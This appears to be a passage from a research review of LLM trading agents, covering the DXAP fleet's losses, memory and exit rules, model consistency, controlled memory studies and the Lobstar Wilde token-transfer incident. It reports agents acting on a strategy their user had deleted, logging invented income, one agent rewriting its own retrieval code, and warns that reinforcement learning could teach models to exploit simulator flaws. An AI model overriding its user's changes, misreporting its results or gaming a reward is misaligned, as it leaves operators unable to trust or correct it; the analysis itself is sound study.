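The schedule suggests a simpler explanation for the withdrawals. A week before trading began, DXRG (2026) announced that the tournament would end on day 21, and both winners and losers collect what they have left when an event closes. Users could withdraw unspent ether earlier, and some may well have done so because of losses, but a total for the whole event doesn't distinguish them from users who waited for the end. A higher rate of early withdrawal from losing vaults than from winning ones would be evidence that losses drove users to leave.

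Users may also have had an incentive to keep losing agents trading. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) describes a token handout at the end, weighted 80% by trading volume, 10% by time active and 10% by retention. This would have been an incentive only if users knew about it in time, and the review is a weak source. It gives the number of memecoins as 16, which was the original plan rather than the final number.

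The 92% is more useful for working out who lost. Users as a group got back most of their ether, but the median vault lost half its stake. Some of that ether may never have been traded. If that doesn't explain the gap, larger vaults must have done better than smaller ones, or a minority of winners must have taken much of what the others lost. These winners, like Alpha Arena's, may just have been lucky, whereas market selection would favor skilled traders.

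## The DXAP fleet: memory files, order rules and the search for better agents

DX Research Group's second fleet, DXAP, traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June 8 to August 15, 2026. Most of its accounts were paper accounts, which started with a simulated $10,000 and traded at live prices, so most of the losses described here involved no real money. Users created the agents, the lab kept revising the software, and the agents could write to memory files. The agents produced 14,596 fills (executed orders) over 231,638 turns.

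Memory, new code and the choice of agents could each have corrected the fleet's losses. Only the code changes clearly reduced them, and even those did not make the agents profitable.

### How the fleet lost

Users created more than 500 agents, of which 91 to 117 were active at a time. On July 22, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the same base model, Qwen3.7-Plus. Each agent took a turn on a schedule, from every 15 minutes to every four hours, or when a condition it had set was met. As in DX Terminal Pro, users controlled their agents with five sliders and a written strategy.

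By July 26 the fleet had lost $217,000. Barton and colleagues calculate that it would have lost $148,000 even without fees. They also compared the agents with 1,961 ordinary Hyperliquid traders over similar periods. In the week to August 15, 15% of the active agents and 53% of the human accounts made money.

The comparison favored the agents. Their simulated accounts paid no funding charges (regular payments between the two sides of a perpetual future) and always traded at the quoted price. The simulator also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. The lab recorded 5,035 fills with real money, but these came from only six users, in positions of $14 to $2,000. In most of its analysis, the lab treated the fleet as one population.

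### Did memory cause losses?

Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to make less money. The correlation of -0.200 was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in profit between agents.

Some records show how memory could do harm. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that someone had deleted from its settings, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks after the deletion. Other agents recorded income from funding payments, which the simulator never made.

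The agent was arguably consistent, since its memory file kept it pursuing the same strategy after the user had deleted it. But if the user had deleted the strategy because it was losing money, the memory file would have undone the user's response to the loss. *STALE* (2026), a test of outdated memories, describes a similar failure outside trading. A system that had correctly recorded a move from Seattle to Austin still gave advice for Seattle when a question assumed the old address.

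The agents also struggled to keep their files short. About two thirds of the 77,269 memory operations were compactions, in which the model rewrites its file to save space, but 40% of these (roughly 20,000) made the file longer. Agents could also keep journals, but all ten agents that the lab sampled had left theirs empty. There is little sign that the agents used the rewriting to work out why trades had failed.

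This evidence doesn't show whether memory caused the losses. Losses may have led agents to write more, since a losing agent has more to write about. Frequent trading may also have caused both. An agent that trades often has more to record, and in this fleet positions held for less than an hour lost 0.15% on average, while those held for more than a day gained 0.23%. Barton and colleagues don't report a correlation adjusted for trading frequency.

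Memory probably did some harm, given the deleted strategy and the invented income, but trading frequency could explain much of the correlation. The lab could test this by turning memory off for a random half of the agents. In controlled tests outside trading, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that a model was 43.2% accurate when it kept rewriting its memory and 76.6% accurate when it kept the raw records, so harm from rewriting is at least plausible.

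### Leverage came from the settings

If these agents learned from their losses, they would probably borrow less after losing, or at least when the market became riskier. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the coin's price had been in the 24 hours before the trade.

| Group | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return |
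|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 times | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 times | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5 times | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5 times | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 times | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 times | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was the same in every group, although prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the least volatile. At five times leverage, a price move of about 20% against the position uses up the collateral. That is about 13 typical daily moves in the least volatile group and just over two in the most volatile.

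This is reckless, but it could be consistent with the agent's expected returns. A trader who wants the fastest long-run growth should set leverage roughly in proportion to the expected return divided by the square of volatility. By that rule, using the same leverage at 5.7 times the volatility makes sense only for someone who expects about 32 times the return.

The agents more likely took their leverage from their users' settings. Each step up on the risk slider added about 0.4 to the leverage multiple, and when a user named a figure in the written strategy, the agent followed it closely. Recent profit and loss had no comparable effect on position size or leverage.

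The worst losses were also linked to settings. Liquidations were only 3.2% of closed positions but 74% of gross losses. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 hit agents that followed price momentum with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum, a combination that made up about 11% of positions. Momentum agents on lower frequency settings had 411 positions and no liquidations. If the frequency setting itself caused the liquidations, a user could have removed most of this risk by lowering it.

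The lab tried to make agents more careful by requiring them, in the prompt, to calculate and state their liquidation distance before opening a position. This is how far the price would have to move to wipe out the position. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened positions, but still chose the same sizes. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often than those without one (5.8% against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents stated the distance when they already intended an aggressive trade, so the calculation itself may not have increased the danger.

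Agents in a smaller fleet had better information about their past losses but also responded little to them. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report on four agents that their company, Hygentra, ran from February to August 2026. The agents closed 2,627 positions, 18% of them with real orders on Hyperliquid. The model could use a tool to see its past trades with their profits and losses, and the prompt included an instruction to use that record. After a loss, none of the agents traded more often or accepted a larger potential loss on the next trade, and one accepted a smaller potential loss.

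Hygentra describes this consistency after losses as discipline, and it is an advantage over people who take bigger risks to win their money back. But an agent that behaves the same way after a loss may also have learned nothing from it. One of the four agents passed nearly all of the company's discipline tests and still lost money on the average trade.

### How a stop and a target reduced losses

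Changing the order software worked better than asking for a calculation. The lab examined what would happen if every new position had a fixed stop at a 2% loss and a fixed target at a 4% gain. If an agent buys a coin at $100, the software immediately places one order to sell at $98 and another at $104. The position closes at whichever price is reached first, without consulting the model again.

This rule improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.57. The comparison pairs results for the same positions with and without the rule, so it appears to be calculated from recorded prices rather than from a live trial.

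Most of the gain came from the 205 liquidated positions, which would have done 7.17 percentage points better on average. Spread over all 6,400 positions, that is worth 23 basis points. The other positions would have done 16.6 basis points better on average, which adds 16 basis points to the overall gain.

The stop rule removes the model's later decision about whether to hold after a 2% loss, but it doesn't change the model's preferences. The model can still choose the same coin, for the same reason and with the same leverage, and it would still hold after the loss if the software gave it the choice. Any circular preferences among coins would also remain, though the stop would limit each position's loss from price moves.

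An exit rule also can't make an agent better at choosing trades. If a price starts at $100 and moves up and down at random, it reaches $104 before $98 about one time in three. One gain of $4 then offsets two losses of $2, and the trader breaks even before fees. Of the 16 exit rules that the lab tested, 11 clearly improved on what the agents had done, but none was profitable. The best lost 9.5 basis points per position, close to the 11 basis points that the lab's standard fee would take for opening and closing a trade. One would expect about that loss from agents that exit sensibly but can't predict prices.

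The 39 basis points may also depend on the market. Bitcoin fell 20.4% in June and rose 7.3% in July, according to Naja and colleagues. In August, about 78% of the DXAP agents' new positions were bets on rising prices. If the agents also bet mostly on rising prices in June, almost any rule that closed losing positions early would have helped. Such a rule might help less in a rising market.

This kind of protection also depends on working software. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new DXAP positions without their protective orders. At Hygentra, a configuration setting switched off automatic stops and targets from August 13 to 25, while the company was moving its infrastructure. Hygentra also calculated that if every loss by its losing agent had ended exactly at the planned stop, the average loss per trade would have shrunk by about half, from 0.043% to 0.023%, but the agent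 would still have lost money.

Developers could also change what the agents bought. The DXAP harness showed each agent a list of nine coins: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most heavily traded. Agents made 46.5% of their trades in listed coins, compared with 8.9% expected from random picks. They chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar market condition but not listed. An agent's apparent preference for a coin could therefore depend on where a developer cut off the list.

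### Past winners were hard to tell from lucky ones

Moving money from bad agents to good ones works only if the good ones can be identified in advance. Barton and colleagues ranked agents by their results in one period and checked whether that ranking predicted the ranking in the next. The correlation was +0.018 (p = 0.93), where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. An investor who had moved money to the earlier winners would have done little better than one who chose agents at random.

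If the p-value for that figure comes from a standard test, it implies a sample of only two or three dozen agents, too few to rule out a moderate amount of skill. A second test, which compared blocks of the record, found a correlation of 0.070 (p = 0.118). The same reasoning implies about 500 comparisons, which makes this result much better evidence against strong persistence, though a slight lasting advantage remains possible.

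Chance had a large effect on results. When the lab ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other made $21. In another pair, one made $9 and the other lost $75. Groups of agents with identical prompts ended up about $3,500 apart, so anyone who funded the better group would have chosen it for results that came from luck.

The result for Hygentra's four agents is similar but weaker, because there were so few of them. The top agent changed in 7 of 13 pairs of consecutive weeks. Random rankings would have produced a change about 71% of the time, or in roughly nine pairs. The difference is too small to mean much. One agent led in 10 of the 18 weeks for which the company could rank the agents, but it also made the largest bets on price moves, which helps an agent reach the top of a weekly table.

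Investors in DXAP could have acted on how users had configured the agents, though not on the agents' past rank. Liquidations were concentrated in one combination of settings, which suggests that investors could have avoided the most dangerous agents by checking for it. This would have reduced losses but not identified a winner. Barton and colleagues divided the fleet by strategy, prompt and starting group, and found no group that was reliably profitable.

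Capital withdrawal could play little part in this fleet because most of the money was simulated. Only about a fifth of the agents were active at any time, so users evidently stopped running many of them. The study doesn't report whether they stopped because of losses.

### When the same model makes a different trade

An operator might also try replacing the model. In June 2026 the lab tested Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7 on 416 situations from the live record. It scored each decision by regret, the gap between its result and the best result available in that situation. All three models averaged between 263 and 265 basis points, and the lab could not distinguish them statistically. Testing Claude cost $203.61, compared with $8.25 for Qwen3.7-Plus.

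The models differed much more in how consistently they answered the same case. In a separate test of 280 cases, the lab removed the option of staying out of the market and gave each model every case three times. Claude changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of cases, while the two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%.

For comparison, a model choosing evenly between two trades would change its answer at least once in three tries 75% of the time. With four equally likely trades, the figure is 94%. The Qwen models therefore behaved much as if they were picking at random among three or four trades. Claude's 35% is the rate expected from a model that picks one of two trades about 87% of the time.

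The flips did not measurably hurt results in the replay. The models' choices ranked almost exactly where random ones would, so swapping one for another loses nothing on average. Consistency might matter more for a model that could predict prices.

An agent can change its choice without having incoherent preferences. It may be nearly indifferent between two trades, or both may fit a loosely worded strategy. The lab also removed the option to do nothing, which may have been the one the model preferred. *The Price of Thought* (2026) found that a model can rank a set of assets in nearly the same order each time and still never select exactly the same group to buy and sell. Small differences near the cutoff are enough to change the selection.

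To find incoherence in variable choices, one has to compare at least three options. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, set out two tests. Write $P_{XY}$ for the probability that a model picks X over Y. If the model has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, then

$$P_{XY} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P_{YZ} \ge \tfrac12 \quad\text{imply}\quad P_{XZ} \ge \tfrac12 .$$

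Suppose a model picks bitcoin over ether, ether over solana, and bitcoin over solana, each 60% of the time. Its answers vary, but its usual choices fit a single ranking. If it picked bitcoin over solana only 40% of the time, its usual choices would form a cycle.

Even then, the model might be switching among several rankings, each of them consistent. For three options, that explanation requires

$$P_{XY} + P_{YZ} - P_{XZ} \le 1$$

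for every way of assigning the options to X, Y and Z. The example with the cycle passes this test. A model that always picked bitcoin over ether and ether over solana, but picked bitcoin over solana only half the time, would fail it.

Researchers have used such methods to find real inconsistency outside trading. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas and factual comparisons. They found cycles that a single ranking with random errors could not explain, even when the prompt and option order stayed fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Mixtures did less well in Wasson and colleagues' study of 60 sets of moral choices by five models, where one ranking fitted 36 sets and a mixture fitted only 13. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because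 Wasson and colleagues required the probabilities to fit exactly, while Chawla and colleagues tested which description predicted better.

The DXAP replay did not compare options in sets of three, so nobody knows whether its agents had cycles of this kind. A high rate of flipping can occur with or without them.

Flipping could still be expensive in live trading. An agent that chooses bitcoin at ten o'clock and ether at eleven pays a fee to switch, even if its preferences are consistent at any one moment. The replay could not measure this cost because it treated each situation separately. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often bought immediately after selling, or sold immediately after buying. Showing the models their past actions or telling them to wait between trades did not eliminate the problem. The paper proposes that the model write a trading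 program once and that ordinary software run it. This leaves the model with fewer decisions to make, as the stop and target do.

### Retraining as a fourth place for adaptation

Developers can also respond to a loss by training a new version of the base model on records of past trading. Unlike switching to another general-purpose model, this stores the lesson in the model's weights, where it can affect decisions without a note or rule in the prompt, although people still choose the records and the measure of success.

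As a first step, DX Research Group trained a model called DX-SFT-0.3 on 41,203 turns from its harness, using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce examples. The score on the lab's own test of trading decisions improved from 119 to 96 (lower is better), but the lab does not claim that the model can trade at a profit. Because the fleet lost money, the value of training on its turns depends heavily on which turns the lab selected, and Barton and colleagues don't explain that selection.

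If a lesson is sound, training it into the model has an advantage over storing it in memory. According to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026), adaptation through the prompt is temporary and limited to what fits in the prompt. *From Feedback Loops to Policy Updates* (2026), which covers the search for signals that predict prices, says that long records of past attempts can make the useful information hard to find. Its system instead trains the model on the results of those attempts.

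The lab next plans to use reinforcement learning, in which a model would try several continuations of a recorded situation and be rewarded for the better ones. *FinSMART* (2026) already trains a small language model this way to judge financial news, with actual market returns as part of the reward. Reinforcement learning is closer to the process described in the argument from competition than a memory file or a spending limit is, because losses would directly change how the model tends to choose. An agent that paid fees on trades that only returned it to its starting position would receive a lower reward, and training could in principle remove this behavior.

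A single loss contains little information. *EvolveTrade* (2026), which describes an agent that revises its own trading instructions, notes that a loss may follow from bad reasoning or from an unavoidable market shock. A gain can be equally misleading. Training can average over many trades, but agents that trade on the same day share the same market, so thousands of turns may contain only a few dozen independent observations.

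A model may also learn to exploit the simulator. *Agentic Trading* warns of this in general, and DXAP's paper accounts had obvious flaws to exploit. They charged no funding, filled every order at the quoted price and liquidated positions late. A model rewarded for profits in that simulator could learn to hold large, heavily leveraged positions that a real exchange would close.

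## Controlled tests of whether trading memory helps

The DXAP fleet's records could not show whether memory caused losses. Other researchers have compared agents with and without memory in the same market, using simulated money.

In the most informative live test, memory made agents more cautious and reduced their worst losses. No experiment clearly shows that memory made agents better at choosing trades.

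### From a trade to a lesson

Most trading memories follow designs from 2023. That year brought Reflexion, a method in which a language model writes notes on its failed attempts at a task, and FinMem, a trading agent that ranks its memories by age, relevance and importance. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Record: the harness saves a trade, the market conditions, the agent's reasons and the eventual profit or loss.
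2. Reflect: the model reads the record and writes down why the trade worked or failed.
3. Store: the harness saves this lesson.
4. Retrieve: before a later decision, the harness finds lessons from similar situations.
5. Act: the model reads the lessons along with current market data and chooses a trade.

The systems differ most in how they reflect on past decisions. The agent in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) revises its memory of price patterns based on how its trades turned out. In *An Adaptive Multi Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025), a model writes a daily critique and is instructed to judge whether the reasons supported the decision, as well as whether it made money. The system's weekly suggestions come from fixed text that the developers wrote to imitate a human supervisor.

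Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, describe a memory in enough detail to follow a lesson through it. Each lesson has a condition, an observation and a rule, such as "when bitcoin is near a recent high and momentum is strong, avoid buying". The harness rejects a new lesson if it is nearly identical to an old one. When the agent searches its memory, the harness ranks each lesson by

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times \text{similarity} + 0.2 \times 0.5^{\,d/7},$$

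where similarity measures how closely the lesson matches the agent's description of the present situation, and $d$ is the lesson's age in days. A three-week-old lesson with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.745, so it ranks just below a new lesson with a similarity of 0.7, which scores 0.76. The formula takes no account of whether following the lesson made money.

### Smaller losses, and often smaller gains

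Zhao and colleagues tested this memory from April 13 to May 13, 2026. Each of five models ran one account with the memory and one without. Every account started with a simulated $10,000 and could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks at live prices. The agents made decisions every four hours. In the table, tail loss is the average return over the worst 5% of measured periods.

| Model | Lessons stored | Return without memory | Return with memory | Tail loss without memory | Tail loss with memory |
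|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | +3.45% | +1.99% | −0.41% | −0.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | −0.12% | +1.78% | −0.45% | −0.05% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | +3.46% | +2.14% | −0.66% | −0.61% |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | −2.07% | +0.84% | −1.10% | −0.27% |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | +6.83% | +0.33% | −0.70% | −0.32% |

Tail losses shrank for all five models. Returns rose for two models and fell for three, and the average return fell from 2.3% to 1.4%.

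In the logs, the agents appear to have mostly stored advice to be careful. On May 7 and 8, DeepSeek retrieved a lesson about waiting when trading volume was very low, and left $9,330 in cash. Its account without memory held bitcoin, solana and BNB, and by May 13 was $185 behind the account with memory. Caution cost Qwen some gains while solana was rising. Its account without memory bought solana and grew from $10,504 to $10,758, while the account with memory kept retrieving cautious rules, stayed out and grew only from $10,069 to $10,100.

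As with Alpha Arena's Monk Mode, smaller bets alone could explain some of the smaller losses. If Qwen's account without memory had halved every position, its tail loss would have been about 0.35%, close to its tail loss with memory, and it would still have gained roughly 3.4%. Memory also reduced GPT-5.4's and Gemini's returns by a larger percentage than their tail losses. For these three models, memory was a worse way to reduce risk than making smaller trades. DeepSeek and Grok had both higher returns and smaller tail losses with memory, so for them memory may have done more than reduce the size of their bets.

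Two of Qwen's stored rules could make its choices less coherent. One was to hold a position that was down 2% to 4% and wait for good news, and the other was to consider selling part of a position that was up 3% to 8% if a momentum indicator was very high. Both rules depend on the price the agent originally paid. An agent whose only goal is final wealth would ignore that price, because it doesn't affect the coin's future price. Under these rules, two accounts with identical holdings could act differently because they bought at different prices. Many human investors similarly keep losers and sell winners.

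Storing more lessons did not lead to more benefit. Gemini stored the most and had the smallest improvement in tail loss. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but added only one lesson, because it repeatedly concluded that it already had the rule it needed.

The test used only one account per model in each condition, and in the DXAP fleet even identical agents had ended up with different results. If memory had no effect and the five comparisons were independent, all five tail losses would improve by chance about one time in 32. But the accounts shared a market, so the evidence is weaker than that. The agents "without memory" could still look up their recent decisions and profits, so the test measured what written lessons add to a plain record of trades.

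Agent Market Arena, an earlier live test, shows how caution can make an agent with memory look skillful. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four agent designs on five models from August 1 to September 30, 2025. The agents made one simulated trade a day in each of Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. One design, DeepFundAgent, used memory of its past portfolio changes. Its Sharpe ratio on bitcoin was 2.45, compared with 0.28 for buying and holding, which Qian and colleagues took as a sign that memory helps agents adapt.

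That ratio came from a single model, GPT-4.1, which earned 0.44% in two months. Its annualized volatility was 1.08%, compared with 30% for bitcoin, so it must have stayed out of the market nearly every day. Buying and holding earned more, 0.66%. With the other four models, the same design returned between −8.24% and +1.67% on bitcoin. The arena also lacked a clean control, because InvestorAgent, its simple baseline, had a memory module too.

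### Which lesson deserves the credit?

A memory can improve an agent's choices only if the system finds out which lessons help. The obvious method is to reward a lesson when a trade that used it makes money. FinMem does this by raising the importance of memories that informed profitable decisions.

*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) shows why judging a lesson by the profit that follows its retrieval works badly. If an agent retrieves a lesson just before the whole market rises, then buys and makes money, the lesson gets the credit even if the agent would have bought without it.

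To separate a lesson's effect from the market's, Wu and colleagues had a model make the same decision eight times, with different combinations of four retrieved lessons. Each lesson appeared in half of these drafts. Its contribution is

$$c = \bar U_{\text{with}} - \bar U_{\text{without}},$$

the average result of the four drafts with the lesson minus the average of the four without it. A result here is the return minus a penalty for risk. All eight drafts face the same price changes, so gains or losses that they share cancel out. Ordinary credit uses only the first average, which equals

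$$\bar U_{\text{with}} = \bar U + \frac{c}{2},$$

where $\bar U$ is the average of all eight drafts. If the drafts gain 4% on average and a lesson adds 0.1 percentage points, the lesson gets a credit of 4.05%. If the drafts lose 4% the next month, the same lesson gets −3.95%, though it helped just as much.

On historical market data, the credit assigned to a lesson had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the return of a portfolio split equally among all assets. Its correlation with the lesson's actual contribution was only −0.03 to 0.11, so the agents were learning which lessons they had happened to read before the market rose.

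Better measurement did not solve the problem. In one test, with four stocks and cash over 149 days in 2020 and 2021, the lessons had a detectable effect on about 85% of days, but those that had helped in the past did not reliably help later. Wu and colleagues built their system to act on a lesson's measured value only after such values had predicted results on new dates. In two of the three sets of market data, the system acted on these values for at most 0.6% of decisions. In the third, it did so for about 15%, and those decisions earned slightly less than its cautious fallback would have.

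In the four-stock test, the older methods did worse than an equal split, which earned 10.45 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a day after the risk penalty. The model earned 8.43 without memory, 8.47 with a version of FinMem's scoring rule and 7.29 with Reflexion. Wu and colleagues' system earned 10.40, mainly because its fallback stays close to an equal split. When the other methods used the same fallback, they came within 1% of that result.

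Memory did work in a simulation where the researchers planted twelve artificial lessons: three useful, six neutral and three misleading. After ten simulated years of monthly decisions, with effects of medium strength, ordinary credit had a correlation of only 0.08 with the lessons' true quality, while comparing drafts reached 0.81. So an agent can learn from its trades if the lessons stay true for years and the system credits them properly. The historical tests gave little sign that the agents' real lessons stayed true that long.

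### Does reflection add anything?

*AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most favorable results for memory. Its system starts with five ways of using memory, from ignoring it to retrieving a lot of it, and gradually favors those that have produced better results. From time to time the model reviews a batch of trades, writes an explanation of what went wrong and adds it to the next prompt. It can also write a new retrieval method.

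In one run, the agent lost money in a falling market. The model attributed the loss to misleading memories from rising markets and wrote a filter that selected memories by market condition. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, then rose from 0.19 to 0.38. The model had found a weakness in its own harness and changed the code, which is a small version of what Omohundro expected of self-improving AI, although it did so after a loss and within limits the developers had set.

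Xu and colleagues tested the agents on ten stocks. They used 140 trading episodes for learning, 40 for choosing among settings and 28 for the final test, during which all learning stopped. The Sharpe ratios below are averages of five runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Equal split among the stocks | 0.70 |
| Agent without memory | 1.35 ± 1.03 |
| Simple rule that favors recent winners | 1.44 |
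| Agent with memory | 1.68 ± 0.96 |
| Agent with memory and reflection | 2.13 ± 0.47 |

Average performance improved with memory and again with the full system, but the runs varied too much to establish that memory or reflection caused the improvement. The gap between the agents with and without memory is only about half its standard error. The p-value is 0.38 for the full system's lead over the agent with memory alone and 0.18 for its lead over the agent without memory. All the runs used the same 28 test episodes, so repeating them measures randomness in the agent but not how much the results depend on the market conditions in those episodes.

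Two methods that assigned credit in more elaborate ways made the system worse, lowering its Sharpe ratio to 1.04 and 1.49. They had only 140 noisy episodes to learn from, so they probably added more error than information.

The same method did much better at sorting customer support tickets, where each ticket has a correct answer. Accuracy was 51% without memory, 71% when the system learned how to use memory, and 84% when reflection was added. Runs differed by only about three or four percentage points. The method can evidently learn from experience, and it may have done worse at trading because the feedback there is much poorer.

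Agents may simply respond to any text that sounds like feedback, true or not. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, tested this with five models over 52 weekly decisions on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether. Each model traded under three conditions: with true reports of how risk software had cut or blocked its earlier orders, with false reports in the same format, and with no reports.

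The models lost 22.8% on average with true reports, 27.4% with false ones and 28.5% with none. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best with true reports, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 did worst with them. True reports may have helped some models, though one run per condition is little evidence.

All five models also planned smaller positions toward the end of the true-report runs. On average, their planned exposure fell by 0.48 times the account's value, compared with 0.44 times in runs without any reports. Most of the drop therefore probably had a cause other than learning from the reports, such as the models' response to prices or to their shrinking accounts.

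Xue also ran a small memory test on artificial prices. The version with memory reduced its positions after losses or rejected orders and increased them slightly after steady gains. It returned 42.7%, compared with 42.3% without memory. The memory was a fixed rule in ordinary software, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model can learn from its notes.

### Live prices and remembered prices

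No agents in these tests traded on a blockchain. Zhao and colleagues took cryptocurrency prices from Hyperliquid, but their agents placed no orders there. Only two of the tests used live prices, which matters because a language model may remember prices from before its training ended.

| Test | Prices | Could the model have remembered them? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Live, April–May 2026 | No |
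| Qian and colleagues | Live, August–September 2025 | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Historical, 2020–2026 | Yes, for dates before its knowledge cutoff |
| Xu and colleagues | Historical | Possibly |
| Xue, true and false reports | Historical, with dates in the prompt | Possibly |
| Xue, memory rule | Artificial | No |

Wu and colleagues checked for this directly by giving models only a date. The models could recall something about the next month's returns if the date fell before their knowledge cutoff, but hardly anything if it fell after. Before its June 2024 cutoff, GPT-4.1 mini without memory beat the equal split by 0.08 percentage points a month. From then until the test ended in March 2026, it trailed by the same amount. That change could be chance (p = 0.36). Hiding the dates did not remove the model's pre-cutoff advantage, so either it recognized the period from other clues or recall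 was not the main cause.

The tests also disagree because they used different controls. Xu and colleagues' control agent carried nothing over between episodes, so any record might have helped it, whereas Zhao and colleagues' control agents could already check their recent results. The results also depend on the measure used. Caution lowers tail losses almost automatically and can raise a Sharpe ratio, but it reduces returns when prices rise, as they did overall during the month Zhao and colleagues tested.

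### How many trades a lesson needs

*EvolveTrade* tries to tell bad decisions from bad luck by storing the agent's reasons for each holding with the returns that followed, so that the model can look for mistakes in its procedure. This helps when the reasoning contains a visible error. Only a long record can show that a strategy based on sensible reasoning loses slightly more often than it wins.

Suppose a strategy loses 0.1% per trade on average, and the results of single trades have a standard deviation of 3%. After $n$ independent trades, the standard error of the average is $3\%/\sqrt{n}$. For a loss of 0.1% to stand 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the agent needs

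$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 3}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}457$$

trades. Even then, luck would keep the result below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the agent would need about 7,100 trades.

Few agents trade that much. Hygentra's four agents closed an average of about 660 positions each between February and August 2026. At that rate, one agent would need two and a half to three years to close 3,457, and the market would probably have changed by then. A lesson that applies to one trade in twenty would take twenty times as long to test.

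Real trades on the same day are also correlated, because the whole market moves together. If an agent makes ten trades a day with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the test needs 5.5 times as many trades as it would if they were independent. That is about 19,000 trades, or more than five years of daily trading.

Comparing drafts with and without a lesson reduces this problem by removing much of the noise. The number of trades needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation from 3% to 0.3% would reduce the number from 3,457 to about 35. But the comparison still can't help if the lesson stops being true before the agent finishes testing it.

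A mistaken transfer is much easier to learn from. If an operator asks an agent to send $40 and the log shows that it sent $4,000, one record is enough to identify the error, because no later price change could make $4,000 the right amount. The agent could store a useful lesson immediately, but this would prevent a repeat only if the harness retrieved the lesson before the next transfer and the model followed it. A developer could instead add a check that compares the two amounts for every transfer.

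Losses from circular preferences should also be fairly easy to spot, since a record of three swaps could show that the agent ended up with the asset it started with, minus fees. In a real market, though, prices change between swaps, and a model can usually give a new reason for each swap. Showing the model the record may therefore not be enough, and doing so did not stop the quick reversals in AlphaForgeBench.

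## Lobstar Wilde: a loss caused by forgetting that brought in more money

On February 22, 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a memecoin and instead sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens. Estimates of their value range from $250,000 to $450,000. There is no report that anyone then changed how the agent made transfers, yet by the end of the day its wallet held about six times what its creator had put in.

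Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, built the agent on the OpenClaw framework. He described the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under his screen name, pashpashpash. Most of what outsiders know about how the agent works comes from him.

### How the agent gave away its tokens

On February 20, Pash gave the agent $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, along with trading tools and an account on X. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he publicly told it to become a millionaire and make no mistakes. Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun.

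Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, sent the agent 5% of the supply and named its wallet as the recipient of trading fees, so it earned money whenever anyone bought or sold the coin. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for people who begged in its replies, then mocking them in public. The posts attracted attention, which increased trading and fees.

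Pash describes the loss as follows:

1. The agent's conversation came to include a tool call whose name was longer than 200 characters. The company serving the base model rejected every request that contained it, and the agent was inactive for more than six hours.
2. Pash tried to have the conversation summarized, but got the same error. He then started a new session, which began without the old conversation.
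3. He told the agent to catch up by reading its past conversations. Within minutes it was behaving as it had before the crash.
4. A user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR to send him.
5. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all and sent them.

The agent could have worked out how many tokens it had bought by checking its balance before the purchase as well. It could also have estimated the number from the price. If $300 had bought 5% of the supply, the whole supply of LOBSTAR would have been worth $6,000, but the market valued it at between $5 million and $9 million.

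### What survived the reset

Pash describes three layers of memory in OpenClaw.

| Layer | What it holds | After the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages, tool calls and their results | Missing from the new session |
| Files on disk | The agent's identity, tools and notes, which the harness adds to the prompt of each new session | Intact |
| Searchable notes | An index of those files that the agent can search by meaning | Intact, but only as complete as the files |

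The agent had learned about its 52 million tokens during the old conversation but never saved that to a file. After the reset, the files restored its personality and tools, but it could not learn what it owned from them or from a search of its notes.

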